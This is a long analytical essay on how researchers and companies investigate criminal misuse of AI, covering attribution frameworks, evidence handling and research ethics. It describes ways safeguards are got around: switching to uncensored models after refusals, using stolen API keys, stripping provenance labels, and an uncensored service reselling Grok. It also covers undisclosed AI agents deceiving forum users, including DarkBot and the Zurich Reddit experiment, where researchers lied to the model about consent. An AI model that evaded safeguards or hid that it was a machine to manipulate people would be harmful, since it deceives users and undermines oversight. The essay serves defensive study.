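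Logs from an attacker's computer can also cover several companies' tools. Talos watched one person give up on a model with safety restrictions and switch to an uncensored one, which completed the task. The first model's provider would have seen only that the user stopped after a refusal, and might have counted that as a success. But Talos could only study people whose logs it obtained, so the most careful attackers are probably underrepresented.

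### Forum talk and actual use

Forums show much less criminal AI use than these logs do. AI hardly came up on the dark-web fraud forum that Sundriyal and colleagues studied. Hughes and colleagues found that few of the threads with possible AI terms in the Cambridge archive were about using AI to write code or hack.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's. All 832 accounts were in its study because they had misused AI, so the study can't show what share of criminals do so. Forum post counts measure how often people discuss AI, and someone who has a coding assistant open all day may not mention it. Claude can also answer many of the questions that beginners once asked on forums, so more use of AI could even lead to less forum discussion.

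Public posts and chat logs both suggest that criminals first found AI useful in the early stages of their work. On the fraud forum, most of the talk about AI was in the hacking community, which covers the earliest of the six stages. In Anthropic's data, most of the work was preparation, and lateral movement made up 0.7% of all observations. The parallel is rough because fraud and network attacks have different stages. The pattern may already be out of date, since AI carried out or directed the work in most of the cyber operations in Anthropic's September report.

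Researchers need to be particularly careful with forum advertisements. The September report describes sellers of cheap access to Claude who secretly sent their customers' requests to a different model. Their software also stole the customers' login details, which the sellers then sold. A researcher who counted the advertisements would have wrongly recorded a trade in Claude access, and the buyers would have confirmed it because they didn't know about the switch.

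A better comparison of chat logs and public posts would follow the same activity in both. If forum members share a prompt or a character description, the provider of a hosted model could search its own records for that text and count the accounts that used it. The forum would show who shared the text and why, and the logs would show whether anyone tried it. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives developers of the most advanced models some encouragement to monitor public forums and social media. It lists this as an example of how they can watch for misuse after release, though they can comply by other means.

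### What company logs leave out

Each company's chat logs show only how its own tools were used. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes a Russian operation that came back after OpenAI banned it and used other companies' tools to make its videos. Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation* reports that ChatGPT wrote only the promotional posts for the fake expert institute in Israel, not the articles on its website.

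Nimmo described another group that OpenAI banned in 2024. Its social media accounts stopped posting for about ten weeks, then resumed with material that OpenAI's models had not produced. Some months later, Anthropic reported that it had caught the same operation using Claude. Nimmo did not know where the operators went next. If they moved to an open-weight model on their own computers, no company has a record of their prompts.

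Logs can also implicate the wrong person, because criminals steal API keys and everything they do with a stolen key appears under its owner's name. The French-speaking activist used stolen keys for a month and mixed the requests with the owners' ordinary traffic.

Prompts are often ambiguous. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) places a "meaningful share" of threat activity in a grey zone, where a request to translate a text or build a website could be innocent or part of an attack. Investigators then need evidence from outside the chat.

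Outsiders can check some of the published results. Anyone can look for the copied articles on the website of the International Burke Institute, the supposed expert body in Israel, but nobody outside OpenAI can examine the accounts that promoted it or confirm that they were in Russia. Fortune (2026) reports that the institute rejected the suggestion that it was not a legitimate think tank and argued that other people citing its work was no evidence of cooperation. The institute is right that citations alone do not show cooperation. OpenAI's case is stronger because the accounts and the copied articles support each other, but readers have to trust the company about the accounts.

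Companies also choose what to publish. Four of the seven named cases in OpenAI's February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), are covert influence operations. Anthropic's September report covers seven areas of harm, including cyberattacks, influence operations, fraud and weapons, but not sexual deepfakes or abusive character chatbots. The companies may handle such misuse through bans and reports to child-protection bodies. As a result of these publishing choices, though, outsiders know a good deal about how propagandists use chatbots and very little about how members of a misuse community do.

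### The privacy of everyone else

To find these cases, a company has to run detection software on the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong. Many of these people tell a chatbot things they would never post, such as details about their health or marriage.

Because misuse is rare, false alarms are as much of a problem here as in coordination analysis, and each one may expose a private conversation. If one conversation in 10,000 were malicious, and the software caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, employees checking the flagged conversations would read about eleven innocent ones for each malicious one.

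Outside leads can reduce this intrusion. When WhatsApp or a forum researcher reports a particular scam, investigators can start with a few accounts and have less need to search everyone's conversations. This is a good reason to combine public monitoring with telemetry, as long as companies also share only the information the case needs.

Publishing findings from chat logs also carries risks for the people described. Guru and colleagues anonymised the data on the 832 accounts. The September report reveals more about some individuals, including several operators' online aliases, the two undergraduates' field of study, and one student's internship and job interviews. The details about the students may have come from their conversations with Claude. The case against them may be sound, but a wrongly identified student would struggle to correct the error because the company holds the evidence.

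Reading private chats is easiest to justify when the harm never becomes public, as when someone tries to make sexual images of a child, because forum monitoring can't find that person. It is much harder to justify for propaganda, where investigators can often start from public posts and ask the company about the accounts behind them.

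## How much evidence is needed to say who is responsible?

Whether investigators start from public posts or a company's logs, they eventually have to decide who is behind an activity and how sure they can be. Influence-operation researchers have a framework for weighing this evidence. It also works for AI misuse, but it needs some changes because many disputed claims about misuse concern tools as well as people.

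### The attribution framework

*Attributing Information Influence Operations* (Pamment and Smith, 2022) sorts evidence into three kinds. Technical evidence consists of digital and financial traces. Behavioural evidence concerns how the operators work, including their tactics, techniques and procedures. Contextual evidence covers the content, the political circumstances and who stands to benefit. Each kind can come from open sources, a company's proprietary data or classified government intelligence. Investigators also make a legal and ethical assessment, which includes deciding whether to publish a claim.

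| Source | Technical | Behavioural | Contextual | Legal and ethical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Domain ownership, IP addresses, economic ties | Posting, sharing and following patterns | Storylines, language, politics, who benefits | Risk of a lawsuit, research ethics, risk of becoming a target |
| Proprietary | Data from a platform's own systems | The same, with fuller platform data | The same, plus suspected links to earlier takedowns | Political and commercial interests, data protection |
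| Classified | Intercepted signals, company data under warrant | The same, plus intercepted signals and human sources | The same, plus secret political assessments | Strategy towards the actor, political interests, data protection |

An investigator can use the matrix to tell readers which kinds of evidence support a claim without revealing the evidence itself. Readers often need that information. Pamment and Smith called public attribution "dysfunctional" after reviewing 59 reports by 24 organisations. Only 19 reports made their own attribution, while 26 repeated someone else's, ten added evidence to someone else's, and four made none.

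Platforms often told a few trusted research teams about a coming takedown. The teams then looked for public evidence to support a conclusion the platform had reached from data the teams couldn't see. Three reports that agree with a platform may therefore repeat its finding without independently confirming it.

### A test on Russian campaigns

Smith and colleagues tested the framework on Russian campaigns in January 2026, mostly with open sources. They concluded that a sound attribution needs independent indicators of at least two kinds, a list of the gaps in the evidence and a stated level of confidence.

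One of their examples shows the same caution with technical evidence alone. After the EU banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik in 2022, analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a think tank, searched for substitute websites. They counted a site as part of RT's network only if it matched on at least two indicators, such as an IP address and a Google Analytics code, which sends several sites' visitor statistics to one account. A matching IP address alone would have proved little, because many sites can share one. The Russian foundation's website mentioned earlier shares its address with about 1,700 others.

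For behavioural evidence, Smith and colleagues used DISARM, a catalogue of about 391 behaviours, each with its own code, to analyse a false story that Poland was planning to annex western Ukraine. One code, for deceptively edited images, covers forged photographs of billboards on which a Polish general seemed to claim old Polish lands. Others cover a misleading clip of the Polish president and a fake BBC News video.

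These codes describe what someone did, and many actors forge images or imitate the BBC. An unusual combination of techniques is better evidence of who is responsible than any one technique.

The most thorough test concerned stories about corruption in Ukraine. Analysts collected more than 130,000 messages from July to December 2023 and identified 86 incidents, each with at least six messages on the same theme. In a sample of 50 incidents, several Telegram channels posted the same content within one to three minutes of each other. In one incident on Ukrainian news pages, 11 accounts left 19 nearly identical comments that matched templates from a Russian Telegram channel.

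Smith and colleagues rated the technical evidence moderate to high and the behavioural and contextual evidence high. Although they had no payment records or contracts, they concluded with high confidence that the campaign was "state-shaped to state-coordinated" by Russia.

Those terms come from a ten-stage scale of state responsibility that Jason Healey devised for cyberattacks. In the first three stages, a state forbids an attack and helps to stop it, forbids it but lacks the means to stop it, or knowingly ignores it. In the next three, outsiders run the operation:

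- **State-encouraged:** the government encourages them as a matter of policy. Evidence might include officials repeating the operation's stories.
- **State-shaped:** the government gives some support, such as informal coordination. The operation's stories might change as the government's do.
- **State-coordinated:** the government coordinates the outsiders and offers help, often secretly. Evidence might include contracts or technical support.

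In the last four, the government orders proxies to run the operation, rogue officials run it without approval, or the government runs it itself, either directly or with outsiders integrated into its forces. Smith and colleagues write that proving direct command of an influence operation usually requires private records.

Smith and colleagues are probably right about the corruption campaign, but their contextual evidence deserves a lower rating. The analysts had classed incidents as pro-Kremlin partly because the stories matched Russian propaganda, so the same match can't count as separate evidence of Russian responsibility. The comment templates are much stronger evidence. Because the study had no contracts or internal records, its evidence supports "state-shaped" better than "state-coordinated".

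### Probability and confidence

"Highly likely" describes how probable it is that a judgment is true, while "high confidence" describes how good the evidence behind it is. For example, an analyst might judge it likely that two shops have the same owner, but with low confidence because the only source is a competitor.

People also interpret the words differently, so the British government's probability yardstick attaches numbers to them. "Unlikely" means 25–35%, and "highly likely" means 80–90%.

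For confidence, Microsoft's *An attribution model for influence operations* (2023) adopts the definitions of the US intelligence agencies. The company's analysts use a version of Pamment and Smith's matrix without classified sources and then choose among three levels:

- **High confidence** generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the nature of the question allows a solid judgment. The judgment can still be wrong.
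- **Moderate confidence** means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but isn't good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher level.
- **Low confidence** generally means that the information is questionable or implausible, that it is too fragmentary or poorly corroborated to support solid conclusions, or that analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

These definitions contain no percentages, but Smith and colleagues put Microsoft's levels on a scale from 0 to 100 to compare them with others. On their chart, a score of 70 is "high confidence" under Microsoft's model but only "medium" in STIX, a common format for sharing threat data. They also label their own conclusion about the corruption campaign "high", at 80% or more, although scores of 80 and above are "very high" on their chart in both attribution models. Because two teams can easily use "high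 confidence" to mean different things, Smith and colleagues recommend that everyone define each level they use.

### Three claims about AI misuse

Propaganda researchers mostly want to know who ran a campaign. Researchers of AI misuse often have three questions to answer: whether an item was made with AI, which model produced it, and who is responsible. An investigator can have excellent evidence on one question and none on the others, so each answer needs its own level of confidence.

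| Claim | What outsiders may find | What the AI company may hold | What police or courts may obtain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone used AI | The maker's own statement, visible errors, results from detection software, origin labels in the file | Matching output in its logs | Prompts and files on the maker's devices |
| A particular model produced it | Sellers' claims, suppliers' names in a website's code, the chatbot's own answers, origin labels | Records of the request | A seller's invoices and supplier accounts |
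| A particular person did it | Reused aliases, contact details, payment addresses | Logins, payments and registration details | Subscriber records, seized devices, testimony |

Evidence that someone used AI is often easy to find in a misuse community, because members discuss their tools openly. Elsewhere, researchers may have to rely on detection software, which makes mistakes, or on an origin label stored in the file.

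Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* (2025), part of a lawsuit over stolen access to its AI services, describes one such label. Images from Microsoft's service carried Content Credentials, a record of a file's origin that named the service. The company alleges that the defendants' software could remove this record and substitute another. An intact label is therefore good evidence of AI use and of the service involved, but a missing label is not evidence of either.

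Companies have no records of how people use open-weight models run privately, and their records for hosted models can be misleading when keys are stolen. "Responsible" also needs a definition, since the person who sold access, the person who typed the prompt and the person who posted the image may be three different people.

### A criminal chatbot and its suppliers

Kriminal is a subscription chatbot for criminals. Its sellers advertised it on a cybercrime network as "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API". In August 2026, the security company ThreatDown concluded that Kriminal was reselling access to Grok, xAI's model. According to ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime*, the website's code listed its suppliers and described Grok as the main engine for all chats. The chatbot identified itself as Grok when the researchers asked what model it was.

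SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* (2026) treats examining the website's code and questioning the chatbot as independent methods that both point to Grok, but they are not fully independent because the same operators control the code and the chatbot. ThreatDown acknowledges that the operators could make the chatbot give any answer, and calls its answers "suggestive, not evidence". The versions also differ, because the code lists Grok 3 models while the chatbot called itself Grok 4.

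The code is more convincing than the chatbot's answer because the code contradicts the seller's advertising. A seller who claims to have no supplier has little reason to plant a supplier's name in the website. By Microsoft's definitions, the Grok finding seems to deserve at least moderate confidence. ThreatDown goes too far in calling the code "proof", because a list of suppliers shows how someone set up a service but not how much it used each one. xAI could check its own records to see how much the service used Grok.

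The evidence about Anthropic's Claude is weaker. The code lists Claude as the model for long documents but doesn't show how the operators got access to it, and SecureWorld notes that the chatbot's answers did not back this up as they had for Grok.

None of this evidence identifies the people who run Kriminal, though their suppliers may each have some of the information needed to do so. ThreatDown points out that the payment company can see a cryptocurrency payment but not what it bought, and that the company carrying the website's traffic can't see what the traffic is for. An outsider can list these companies but can't combine their records.

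### Sellers' claims as advertising

Kriminal's website also claimed more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages. Outsiders cannot confirm these figures, and even if true, they amount to only about eight messages per user.

*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes a similar problem with another service, which the security company Sophos found in an August advertisement. The seller claimed to have a proprietary model with 120 billion parameters, the internal values that a model learns in training. Sophos could not verify this and judged, with low confidence, that the service was built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models. The forum advertisement and the service's website also gave different names and prices for the three subscriptions, which cost $35, $55 and $75 on the forum and $22, $34.75 and $47.14 on the website.

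Sophos also asked the service for a simple malicious program and received source code, but did not run it. This supports the seller's claim that the service answers such requests, but doesn't show that the program works or which model wrote it.

An investigator should treat a seller's claim to have built a new model as probably false until there is other evidence. The Record reports that researchers found newer services sold under the name WormGPT were adapted from existing models. ThreatDown found that Kriminal and three other criminal AI shops relied on legitimate technology providers. Rapid7 (2026), a security company, notes that there is little independent verification of what many of these tools can do.

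Security companies also have an interest in making alarming claims. Scientific American's *Criminal AI is Here* describes one seller's screen recording as an advertising stunt and says alarmist security blogs added to the product's mystique. ThreatDown's page on Kriminal advertises a longer report that warns readers they have "six months to prepare". The page's evidence about Grok may still be sound, but it is worth reading separately from the headline.

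### What a lawsuit revealed about Storm-2139

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate prohibited images. The accounts appeared to belong to ordinary businesses, including companies in Pennsylvania and New Jersey. Microsoft then found that the keys were stolen, though it could not say exactly how the thieves had obtained all of them.

In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten unknown people in a federal court in Virginia. It later named their network Storm-2139. CyberScoop's *Microsoft IDs developers behind alleged generative AI hacking-for-hire scheme* reports that, when it filed the suit, Microsoft could identify the defendants only by the websites and tools they used. It thought at least three of them provided the service and lived outside the United States.

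The court let Microsoft seize a website the network depended on, and Akin's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* dates the unsealing of the case to mid-January 2025. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) reports that members reacted at once. On channels the company was monitoring, they speculated about who the unnamed defendants were. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed the lawyers to blame other people.

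By the end of February, Microsoft had publicly named four people, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but did not name them, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. It divided the network into creators who wrote the tools, providers who adapted and supplied them, and users who made the images.

The lawsuit also gave Microsoft access to discovery, the court process that lets parties demand evidence from each other and from third parties. American courts require a justification for allowing discovery early in a case. In *Dellaportas v. Shahin* (2025), the federal court for the Southern District of New York cites a common test for allowing it to identify an unknown defendant. The person suing must present a plausible initial case and have no way to learn the name without a court order.

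The lawsuit also prompted people to talk. In one screenshot that Microsoft published, an anonymous poster wrote that one of the network's members had accidentally revealed his name on code-sharing sites. Part of the evidence was therefore already public, but outsiders may not have known where to look until people began discussing it. The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme* also links the disruption to a deeper investigation.

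Tips like these are good leads but poor evidence on their own, so they need checking. CyberScoop quotes one email whose writer said that the people Microsoft was suing "don't even sell anything" and named others as the sellers. The writer may have been telling the truth, protecting friends or trying to destroy a competitor.

In its complaint, Microsoft attributes several of the identifications to "investigation and discovery" without separating the two, so readers can't tell how much came from the court's powers, the company's telemetry or frightened members of the network. The complaint also contains only Microsoft's allegations, which are not court findings.

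Microsoft accuses four of the seven alleged users of making harmful images, including sexual images of celebrities without their consent. It says the other three had unlawful access but did not appear to have made anything that broke its rules. Saying that "the network made abusive images" would have hidden this difference.

### What evidence needs to survive in court

An investigator may correctly identify who is responsible and still be unable to prove it, because a post has disappeared or nobody can show that a screenshot is genuine. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the UN's human rights office (OHCHR) and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center, deals with this problem. The guide is for investigators of war crimes and human rights violations and isn't binding on courts, but its approach also suits investigations of AI misuse.

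Before a court will accept an item as evidence, lawyers must typically establish its authenticity (that it is what they claim it is) and its chain of custody (who has held it and what they did with it). The Berkeley Protocol also covers preservation, which means keeping the item unchanged and usable. OHCHR and the UC Berkeley Human Rights Center, which published the Protocol, warn that unsound collection or preservation makes information unreliable for establishing facts in a case.

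If someone offers abusive images for sale in a forum post, an investigator would save the whole page with its address and the time, and note who saved it and how. The investigator would also compute a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, so that a later examiner can confirm that the copy is unchanged. Even an authentic copy proves only that someone posted the offer, not that the seller had the images.

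Research data often fail these tests for good reasons. Medeiros and colleagues paraphrased posts and saved no images, which protects victims, but a court would want the original post and an explanation of how the archive copied it. Keeping a copy of child sexual abuse images is a crime in many countries, so a researcher should report the location to the authorities or an authorised hotline and not collect the material.

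Speed also matters. Microsoft's complaint states that its Azure OpenAI service stored prompts and output for up to 30 days to detect abuse, and some approved customers could opt out of this storage. A researcher who spends three months on a careful paper before alerting the company may find that the best evidence of who made an image no longer exists. It may be better to send the company a short report early and ask it to preserve its records.

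### Four decisions, four thresholds

Investigators have no common standard for how much evidence is enough to say who is responsible. The amount they need depends on what they want to do and on whether someone else can catch a mistake before it causes harm.

| Decision | What the evidence must support | Who can still correct a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research paper | A pattern in a group, without identifying members | Reviewers and later researchers |
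| Account ban | The account broke the rules, whoever was using it | The company, if the user appeals |
| Police referral | Good reason to suspect a crime | Police, prosecutors and courts |
| Public naming | This person, and nobody else, did it | Almost nobody, once the name has spread |

A research paper can use quite uncertain evidence if the researchers report the error rates. If software mislabels 15% of forum comments, the totals may still be useful, but nobody should accuse an individual based on one label.

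A company doesn't need to know who someone is to ban them. According to Microsoft's complaint, software on its Azure service flagged harmful content and patterns of abuse, and employees could review what it flagged. Microsoft then emailed the customer, who usually had a chance to explain or fix the problem. Severe or repeated abuse could lead to suspension. The chance to explain matters because the customer may be a victim whose keys were stolen.

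A police referral needs stronger evidence than a ban because it can lead to a search or an arrest. But the evidence can be weaker than for a public accusation, since police can test it with powers that researchers lack. A good referral separates what the investigator saw from what they inferred, and includes evidence that points the other way. When a child may be in immediate danger, it makes sense to refer the case quickly, even on weaker evidence.

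Naming someone publicly requires the most evidence. Microsoft was preparing criminal referrals for the two people in the United States and kept their names private. It named the four people abroad and published a screenshot of one person's LinkedIn profile. Microsoft didn't explain in its blog post how it confirmed that the profile belonged to the person behind the alias. Its evidence may have been excellent, but readers can't check it, and someone with the same name could be harmed.

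### Why a private person is harder to name than a state

Contextual evidence is much more useful for identifying states than for identifying individuals. Only a few governments might want to persuade Ukrainians that Poland is about to invade, so asking who benefits narrows the list of suspects. But so many people might want a sexual image of a celebrity that asking who benefits barely narrows the list.

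Suppose five governments are equally likely to have run a campaign, and investigators find a clue that is 20 times as likely if one particular government did it than if any of the others did. The probability that this government is responsible rises from 20% to about 83%, which is "highly likely" on the British yardstick. Suppose instead that an anonymous forum member could be any of 10 million people. A clue of the same strength would raise the probability that a particular person is the forum member from one in 10 million to about one in 500,000. Even a set of clues that fits only one innocent person in a million would fit about ten innocent people as well as the culprit, so each of them would have about a 9% chance of being the culprit.

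These numbers are made up, but anyone who matches a common alias, a time zone and a hobby to a social media profile faces the same problem. A payment record or a seized phone can avoid this problem because it may fit only one person, but outsiders rarely have either.

An investigator can make a less specific claim about a state's involvement. Smith and colleagues list several levels, from actors based in a country, to people associated with an organisation, to named individuals working for that organisation on a government's behalf. The nearest equivalent for a misuse community is to describe an alias and its role, such as "a seller with three shops", without identifying the person.

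A false accusation also does more damage to a private individual than to a government. A government has diplomats and spokespeople to respond, while an individual may lose a job or face threats before anyone publishes a correction. Influence-operation researchers have blamed the wrong people before. Smith and colleagues give the example of an EU resident who spreads pro-Kremlin messages. An analyst might leave that person unnamed because the law protects free expression, but direct links to a Russian company could justify naming them.

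Six months after the 2018 Salisbury poisoning, the British government named the two Russian military intelligence officers it accused of the attack. That was an extreme case, with the resources of a state behind the investigation. A researcher with only open sources risks a libel suit and, as Microsoft's lawyers learned, retaliation.

Withholding a name has a drawback too, particularly for a victim who wants to sue the person who made an image of her. But she may not need a researcher to publish the name, because a well-preserved record of the post can help her lawyer ask a court to order the platform to identify the account holder. The accused person can then contest the evidence before a judge.

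## May a researcher join a closed group under a false name?

Evidence linking a seller or an image maker to a real person is often inside a group that outsiders can't read. Joining may require only a false name, or it may require an entire invented backstory. University ethics committees review research on people before it starts, and their main concerns, such as consent and deception, depend on how a researcher joins the group and what they do there.

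### Seven degrees of intrusion

| What the researcher does | What is new at this step |
| --- | --- |
| Reads open pages or an archive | Members don't know, but anyone could do the same |
| Registers an account | The researcher accepts the site's terms and may conceal who they are |
| Pays an entry fee | Money goes to the people who run the forum |
| Enters a closed group with a persona | Members admit someone because of a false impression |
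| Asks questions | The researcher changes what people write |
| Buys or requests material | The researcher adds to demand for the thing under study |
| Lets an AI agent do the talking | People don't know they are talking to a machine, and a small team can hold hundreds of conversations |

Most academic studies fall near the top of this table. Medeiros and colleagues worked from archives and had no contact with the people whose posts they analysed. When they found posts about minors in a 4chan thread, they reported the thread to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Sundriyal and colleagues collected data only from the publicly readable parts of a live dark-web forum, and they created no accounts and posted nothing.

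Registering an account usually involves some concealment. *Online Extremism and Terrorism Research Ethics* (Conway, 2021) describes the common practice among extremism researchers of choosing a pseudonym and a bland profile picture. This deceives hardly anyone where everybody uses a pseudonym. Ethics committees that allow it usually ask the researcher to promise only to read.

In *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*, Jeannot, Marion and colleagues (2026) studied a market for tools that hide malicious software from antivirus programs. They paid a $200 registration fee to see the restricted sections of a Russian-language crime forum. They write that they used this access only to observe, took part in no transactions and had no contact with members. They replaced usernames with neutral labels and slightly altered the few posts they quoted. In their ethics statement, they don't mention a review by an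 ethics committee or that their fee went to the forum's operators.

Closed groups may test newcomers, and a researcher who passes such a test has done more than withhold their name. Conway cites Russian-language hacking forums that asked questions only someone who knew Russia well could answer, and a neo-Nazi forum that asked for a photograph of the applicant's hand or wrist to prove that they were white.

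How a researcher gets into a group and what they do there are separate decisions, and each needs its own justification. The team behind an AI agent called DarkBot asked forum members hundreds of questions but refused to enter any forum that required a payment, an invitation or proof of affiliation. Jeannot and colleagues paid for access but asked members no questions.

### DarkBot, an AI agent that asks criminals questions

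Bossi, Saccani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automated Cyber Threat Intelligence Elicitation in Underground Forums*, built DarkBot because they thought the most useful information was moving from open forums to private channels. It uses eleven language-model agents. Some decide whether a thread is relevant and permitted. Others identify which stages of an attack the thread hasn't covered, write a question about one of those stages and put it into the forum's slang. A final check can block the message. When someone replies, the system decides whether to continue.

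The researchers tested DarkBot in simulation and on real people. In the simulation, it saw only the first post of each of 100 archived conversations and questioned a simulated user. DarkBot recovered 72.8% of the attack techniques in the original threads, compared with 51.4% for a single agent with the same instructions.

For the first live test, the team wrote 20 discussion topics and posted each one on two forums. DarkBot joined only one copy of each. Over seven days, the threads with DarkBot gained an average of 3.85 more pieces of threat intelligence, such as named tools, than their matched copies. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.37 to 7.38, so the true gain could be very small. The published totals, 223 and 154, give a difference of 3.45 per pair, so at least one of these figures is probably wrong.

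In the second live test, DarkBot joined 104 conversations that other people had started and published 213 messages. Nobody accused it of being a bot, and no moderator acted against it. One person confirmed that he still had access to a database he had broken into. In the earlier matched test, someone explained how he used Google's Gemini to create GitHub accounts in bulk, and the researchers reported this to both companies. A passive crawl would not have found this AI misuse, because nobody had posted about it until DarkBot asked.

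The safeguards were more thorough than in most studies of this kind. The university's research ethics committee held a hearing and approved the project, and its data protection officer reviewed the plans. DarkBot stayed out of private chats and downloaded no files. It had to leave a conversation if anyone suspected it was automated, and researchers watched the live tests. It could not discuss drugs, weapons, violence, health or adult material.

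DarkBot's rules ban adult material, so it could not enter a forum for sexual deepfakes. Without that rule, the agent would ask people for details of how they make abusive images, which would be much harder to defend before an ethics committee.

The ethics statement also has weak points. Bossi and colleagues justify the lack of consent by citing guidelines for observational research, and write that the study does not try to "identify, contact, or profile individual users". But DarkBot contacted people by asking them questions and following up on their answers. Although it avoided private chats, the researchers later read the private messages people had sent to its accounts, which included personal Telegram handles. They also suggest that future work could help conversations move to private channels, which would remove one of the study's most important limits.

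### The University of Zurich experiment

A better-known experiment with undisclosed AI drew criticism over its ethics. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes how University of Zurich researchers tested how persuasive a language model could be by using AI to write comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The forum bans AI-written comments, and the researchers did not ask its moderators for permission.

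The accounts' personas included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. A person checked each comment before it was posted. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent. The Decoder reports that the accounts posted 1,783 comments over four months, and that comments tailored to the person they addressed had the highest success rate, at 18%.

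The moderators told their members about the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. Its ethics commission gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but considered the risks minimal and thought suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit banned the accounts, and 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the researchers then decided not to publish.

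An ethics committee reviewed the undisclosed AI study on Reddit beforehand. It told the researchers that the experiment would be "exceptionally challenging" and recommended changes, but its decisions were not legally binding. Retraction Watch later learned that the researchers had not followed the recommendations. The committee now plans a stricter review and will coordinate with communities, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

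The researchers argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the question was important enough to justify breaking the rules. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to test this argument by comparing such experiments to medical studies that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Doctors who run those studies have to show, among other things, that no other method could answer the question and that the infection won't spread to people outside the study.

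The Zurich study does poorly on both. OpenAI had already studied AI persuasion with a downloaded copy of data from the same forum, without experimenting on its users. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 participants to different chatbots, one of which quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. A chatbot someone has chosen to use differs from a stranger on a forum, so Kalla's design doesn't answer exactly the same question. But it shows that researchers can study hidden persuasion without inventing personas like the rape victim in the Zurich study.

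A fake comment could reach thousands of people who never replied to it. These readers were never participants, and nobody could have asked them to leave the study.

DarkBot also hid that it was a machine, but the deception was smaller. It didn't impersonate any real person or claim to have suffered anything, and it asked for information instead of trying to change people's minds. The Zurich researchers could also have asked the moderators, an option Bossi and colleagues probably lacked. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the forum is happy to help researchers who approach it beforehand.

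### Arguments for going in covertly

The most common argument for joining under a false name is that asking for consent would end the research. Conway largely accepts this for studies in which the researcher only reads posts. Contacting thousands of pseudonymous people to ask permission would invade their privacy, and people who know that a researcher is present may behave differently. Asking an administrator to consent on everyone's behalf could also change how people behave.

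The argument is weaker once a researcher starts talking to people, because the researcher can then say who they are. Conway cites Barratt and Maddox, who identified themselves as researchers to users of the dark-web drug market they studied. She takes this as evidence that full disclosure can work even in hostile places, and notes that disclosure may offer some legal protection if the police notice the researcher's activity.

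People who make sexual images of classmates have more reason than drug users to refuse researchers who identify themselves. But they may be less secretive than researchers assume. Medeiros and colleagues found members of the 4chan community openly discussing whether new laws applied to them, and often concluding that the laws did not. Asking for access under a real name would be worth trying before ruling it out.

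Advocates of covert entry also cite the severe harm these groups cause. That harm is a good reason to study them, but it justifies going undercover only if doing so would reveal something that helps reduce it. So far, the most useful discoveries about sexual deepfakes, such as the guides that newcomers depend on and the archive site that stores most of the explicit models, have come from public pages. A researcher who wants to enter a closed group should be able to say what they expect to find there and who could act on it.

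One argument is that members of a big group with an open link can't expect much privacy. Vazquez Llorente, writing about human rights investigators in *Internet Vigilantism or Justice for Mass Atrocities?*, agrees up to a point. She thinks it reasonable to see little difference between a public Twitter feed and a group that has tens of thousands of members and admits anyone with one click. But she compares joining such a group to walking into a nightclub with a bouncer. Few people would object to a visitor who looked around, though they might object to one who moved close enough to record a private conversation or who came in disguise.

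Size and ease of entry are therefore good guides but not conclusive. Some groups start out public and later become private, so members may have joined under different rules. Conway suggests looking at the community's own norms. Researchers who studied illegal online markets found that the users openly held radical libertarian views, and concluded that these users would regard their posts as free for anyone to use.

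American research rules make a similar distinction. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internet Research Ethics* explains, they cover research in which the investigator interacts with a living person or uses identifiable private information. Information is private if the person could reasonably expect that nobody was observing or recording. The rules usually don't cover reading an open forum, but they do cover asking a member a question, even in a public forum.

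Even research on open pages can cause distress. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper whose authors retracted it after extensive complaints, although they had ethical approval. The article also cites a 2021 finding that only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned an ethics board or a similar term.

### Arguments against

According to Conway, some scholars are relaxed about deceiving hostile or dangerous communities, while others consider deception largely impermissible whoever the subjects are. She is more comfortable with researchers concealing their identity, for example with a neutral pseudonym, than with their taking a test of identity, which she thinks needs more debate.

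An AI misuse community might test new members by asking them to post an image. To comply, a researcher would have to make or pass on the kind of material they were studying, and if it showed a real person, that person would be a new victim. It is hard to think of a finding that would justify this.

Another objection is that the group may include people who have done little or nothing wrong, particularly children. Conway mentions a far-right group, banned in Britain in 2020, whose alleged founder was a 13-year-old Estonian. Minors are at least as likely to turn up in AI misuse communities. According to Medeiros and colleagues, nearly 90 schools in 28 countries have reported incidents since 2023 in which students used AI tools to make sexual images of classmates. A group trading chatbots that encourage self-starvation will probably include people who are ill. A researcher with a false profile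 can't easily check ages, and can't offer help without revealing something about themselves.

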